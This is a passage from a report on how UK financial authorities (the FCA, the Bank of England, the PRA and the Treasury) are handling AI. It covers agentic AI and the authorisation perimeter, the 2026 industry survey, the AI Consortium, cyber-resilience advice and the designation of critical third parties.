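The FCA explained how it sees the current regulatory perimeter in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page of 24 November aimed at technology companies and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its product does. Stan (2026) reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that calling itself a technology provider makes no difference, since Parliament sets the boundary.

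A product can also cross the line after launch. Suppose a technology company releases a money assistant and adds a function every few months:

| What the invented assistant does | Activity that may need authorisation |
|---|---|
| Explains how pensions work | Probably none |
| Introduces the user to a lender | Credit broking |
| Recommends a particular investment to suit the user | Financial advice |
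| Moves the user's money | Payment services |

The company might not notice when it crosses from the first row to the third. A language model that retains a user's salary, debts and plans may turn a general explanation into something close to personal advice, even though nobody at the company designed it to do so. The FCA acknowledged that personalised context can make the legal questions more complex. It said it would, if necessary, use its powers against companies that provide regulated services without authorisation.

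Authorised firms also have to prepare for customers who send an AI agent to deal with them. The FCA expects them to work out how they will recognise an agent, what it has permission to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It asked them to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all.

Customers could approve each transaction or let the agent act within set limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Limits are more convenient but easy to get wrong. For example, if a customer allows purchases of up to £100 each, the agent might make ten at £90, spending £900 without breaking the limit. Mills expected that if firms couldn't tell who would bear such a loss, they would probably insist that customers confirm every step, which would remove much of the point of having an agent.

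Some AI products fall outside the FCA's perimeter, and the FCA cannot enforce the Consumer Duty against a company that does nothing requiring authorisation. About 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, according to Mills, and few realise that the formal routes to compensation will not apply. The FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information, backed by safeguards, but users may ignore the disclaimers.

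Mills suggested that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers over such companies. The FCA's next step is an Agentic Policy Sprint, which will bring together firms, technology providers and policymakers. The FCA had not set a date for the sprint when it published the page.

### Did MPs get the guidance they asked for?

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish "comprehensive, practical guidance" for firms by the end of the year. It wanted the guidance to cover how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and senior managers' accountability for harm that AI causes.

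The FCA chose to publish examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules, as Addleshaw Goddard noted. In June it said the examples would address topics such as how firms test models, treat vulnerable customers fairly and explain decisions made with AI. It published them on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawing on its supervision, the AI Lab and its discussions with industry.

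The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to Latham & Watkins's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). They include a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The FCA has since outlined good and poor practice for AI agents, saying that they need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). On 19 November it also launched a platform of real examples of AI in finance (another FCA press release, 2026).

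The FCA therefore met the deadline and addressed both subjects that MPs named, but it is less clear that the guidance is comprehensive. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote in November that the October examples shone "little light on regulatory expectations", and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability (Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*).

A manager can learn from examples what a careful firm does, but not necessarily the minimum that the FCA would accept as reasonable steps. But more exact guidance could soon be out of date. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models during his review, which took less than a year.

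The law firm Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision of firms' AI. It advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Cautious firms may therefore treat the examples much like rules.

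## How do the authorities coordinate on AI, and where do critics see gaps?

The PRA and the FCA have a legal duty to coordinate, but they have to work out for themselves what that means for AI. The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms together, run a discussion group with the industry and issue advice on cyber risk. Since July 2026 the Bank, the PRA and the FCA have also used new powers from Parliament to oversee some of the technology companies that financial firms depend on. Their other joint work relies on persuasion and existing rules.

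### What firms said in the 2026 survey

The Bank and the FCA survey financial firms about AI every two years. They published the fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which asked detailed questions about AI agents.

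Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Few gave the agents much freedom:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

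One firm can appear in several rows. The last row represents about two firms, so one more reply would have changed it a lot.

Sixteen percent of the firms used agents that write to customers automatically, and 34% either used or planned to use them. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. The FPC had asked the Bank and the FCA to study agents in payments and markets, so its request seems to have come before most firms started using them there. But the survey covers financial firms' own agents, so it would miss an agent that a customer uses to move money between banks.

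Firms are also buying more of their AI from outside suppliers, which provided 39% of all reported systems, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning most important to the business, the share rose from 35% to 53%.

*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the total number of highly material systems also rose, although their share of all systems fell from 16% to 7%. Because the share of highly material systems bought from suppliers rose from 35% to 53%, the number bought from suppliers must therefore have grown by more than half. Some of that growth reflects a bigger survey. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents. The figures don't show whether the average firm has more of these systems than it did two years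 ago. Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems in the 2026 survey, so a few large firms' buying decisions could change the percentages considerably.

Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77% for their own, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Applying model risk principles to suppliers' models was difficult, according to 54%. This is awkward for the PRA, which expects banks under SS1/23 to hold bought models to their own validation standards. A supplier's assurance that it has tested a credit model is of limited use to a bank whose borrowers differ from the people in the test.

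Firms' practices also seem to lag behind their written policies. Among firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews of their systems.

In the survey, 86% of respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The Bank and the FCA cautioned against comparing these figures directly because the survey's respondents and scope had changed. Participation was voluntary, and firms with little interest in AI may have been less likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence of how firms that use AI manage it than of how common AI is across the sector.

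### Six years of discussion with the industry

The Bank and the FCA set up the AI Public-Private Forum in October 2020. One of its aims was to find areas where principles, guidance or regulation could support safe use of AI, according to Finextra's *UK regulators set up AI insights forum*. Its final report covered data, model risk and governance.

In October 2022 the authorities published the Bank of England's *DP5/22*, a discussion paper that explained how existing rules applied to AI and asked whether they needed to change. Breeden told MPs in her April 2026 letter that many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to safe and responsible AI. Respondents also suggested guidance that the authorities could keep up to date, asked regulators to coordinate and raised concerns about firms' growing use of third-party models and data. The authorities wrote no separate AI rules afterwards, but in 2023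 the PRA included factors relevant to AI in SS1/23.

The Forum's successor is the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA launched in May 2025. Breeden chairs it jointly with David Geale, the FCA's executive director for payments and digital finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants* includes people from Lloyds Banking Group, Commerzbank, the University of Surrey and techUK, a trade body for technology companies. Members are working on four subjects:

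- concentration risks, including dependence on outside model providers;
- "edge cases", as firms begin to use AI for work that matters more to financial stability, such as assessing credit risk and trading;
- how to make generative AI explainable and transparent;
- how AI could speed up contagion in financial markets.

Most of this list closely follows the FPC's system-wide concerns, but the Consortium can't make policy. Members take part in a personal capacity, and the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) warn against treating the discussions as a sign of future policy. That may make members more candid, but it also means that a good idea can lapse without anyone having rejected it.

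Breeden told MPs that the Consortium would publish a report on its work in 2026. By early December it did not appear to have done so, and the most recent minutes available were from June. The industry would like the Consortium to do more. techUK's report *Agents of Change* (2026), which shares its title with Breeden's speech, proposes a dedicated workstream on governing AI agents that could produce practical guidance. In April, agents were only a topic for the Consortium's general discussions.

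Regulators outside finance share responsibility for some questions about AI in the sector. For example, the invented bank's credit model processes applicants' personal data, so the data protection regulator could investigate it too. The FCA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with the UK's data protection, competition and communications regulators. The Bank is not a member but works closely with the forum, according to Breeden. The Bank also works with the government's AI Security Institute on the risks that frontier AI agents could pose to financial stability.

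### Joint advice on frontier AI and cyber attacks

In a joint statement on 15 May 2026, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told regulated firms and financial market infrastructures to be ready to repair large numbers of software flaws reported by outsiders, and to control who has access to their systems. The authorities also encouraged them to consider automated defences that use AI, because a human team may be too slow against an attack run by AI, according to RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules*.

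Despite that headline, the statement did not create rules. If a bank ignored it, left a known flaw unrepaired and could not make payments for two days, the regulators could not penalise it for ignoring the statement, but they could act if it had broken existing rules on operational resilience. The statement would also make it harder for the bank to argue that nobody had foreseen such an attack.

In July 2026 the Bank of England launched a forum where large firms share what they learn about using frontier AI for cyber defence. The FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre also take part. The forum publishes articles on its main findings. These articles add no regulatory expectations, according to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* page. The forum's industry members are systemically important deposit takers and market infrastructures in groups with UK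 headquarters. A small building society has to rely on the articles, and the Bank acknowledges that some of their content will become outdated.

More detailed work takes place in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs with industry. Its AI Taskforce has published a model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms, since each side might otherwise assume the other is checking for a particular weakness. The group has also written two scenarios of severe but plausible attacks using new AI technology, which firms can use in their own tests.

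### Powers over critical third parties

In 2021 the FPC concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators had more direct oversight, as HM Treasury (2024) recounts. Parliament created the powers for this oversight in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023.

The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties. It generally acts on the regulators' recommendations but can designate a supplier without one, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties* page. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the supplier jointly. They can gather information, assess its resilience and intervene to improve it. Their oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system. Banks and insurers remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

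The regime took effect on 1 January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had designated no companies. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee said it was unclear why the Treasury had been "so slow" and demanded that it designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. Breeden replied in April that Treasury officials were still gathering evidence and that AI providers could qualify too.

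The designations have since come in two rounds:

| Took effect or announced | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Took effect 13 July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Announced 17 November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the government expects the number of designated firms to remain small. The law does not limit how many can be designated.

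The Treasury has therefore met the MPs' deadline for cloud providers, but only partly for AI providers. None of the nine is a specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft do build AI models, and cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models. Whether the regulators oversee those models depends on which services they treat as systemic.

The Treasury could easily act too late if it waits for clear evidence of danger before designating specialist model developers. The first designations came 18 months after the regime took effect. In the survey, 40% of respondents rated dependence on critical third parties a high or severe concern today, and 63% expected it to be one within three years. There is still a reasonable case for waiting, because an outage at a model developer might cause more inconvenience than danger if few firms use AI agents to trade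 or make payments.

Designation would also solve only part of the problem, because the regime is aimed at disruption and would probably do little about a service that keeps running but produces wrong results. Suppose the ten invented banks all use a credit model that runs on one supplier's servers. If the servers fail, none of the banks can process loan applications, and oversight of the supplier's resilience should make such a failure less likely or shorter. But if the servers run perfectly while the model predicts only half the defaults that occur, the supplier may still look resilient. Each bank would have to find the error itself, with help from the PRA's model risk principles, and the FPC would have to notice that all ten had made the same error.

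The Bank of England gave the issue more prominence in its November stability report, where it said that AI was deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. In the survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. techUK argued the same month that UK finance can be "sovereign" without owning its technology, provided that firms have control and choice. techUK's members include companies that sell the technology, but owning a data centre would not by itself help a bank understand a model it had bought. However, such a concentrated market limits the choice that techUK's argument depends on.

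The authorities have not yet settled who will pay for overseeing cloud providers. On 24 November 2026 they asked for views on how to recover the cost, with responses due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### Have the authorities waited too long?

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The Committee published their replies on 16 April. The Treasury agreed with MPs that the safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities for consumers and the economy, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA later published examples of good and poor practice for firms, in October.

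The Bank objected most directly. Breeden wrote that it had "invested heavily" in analysing the risks and would not hesitate to act when justified. She cited the survey, the Consortium, the roundtables with firms and the FPC's analysis. She also cited international work, including a project on sound practices for AI at the Financial Stability Board, which Andrew Bailey chairs.

MPs and the authorities partly disagree about what counts as action. Most of the work on Breeden's list gathers information or encourages good practice. SS1/23 and the critical third parties regime place more direct demands on companies, but the Bank and the PRA designed both for technology in general. MPs were right if they meant that the authorities had imposed few requirements specifically because of AI, but the authorities had not been idle. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026)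 presented the Mills Review as following MPs' criticism, but Mills had begun work in late 2025, before the Committee reported.

The Bank's best argument for waiting to write detailed rules is that, in early 2026, it had found little sign of firms using advanced AI in ways that could threaten the whole system. Rules written then might have dealt with the wrong uses. But waiting works only if the authorities can act quickly once the evidence changes, and their record on suppliers is not encouraging. About five years passed between the FPC's 2021 conclusion and the first designation.

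Like the authorities, firms mostly oppose new rules, as they did in their responses to the 2022 discussion paper and at the PRA's roundtables, but they do not necessarily find the existing rules easy to apply. In a global survey, 69% of industry respondents ranked clearer regulatory guidance as a top priority, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*. Some respondents may have had other countries' rules in mind, but the UK survey found that many firms struggle to apply model risk principles to suppliers' models.

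Better guidance could partly help with that. In the UK survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency into suppliers' systems as a major constraint on using third-party AI. A bank can follow good guidance on questioning its supplier and still get no useful answer. The PRA and the FCA have no obvious power to make an undesignated AI developer open its models to the bank.
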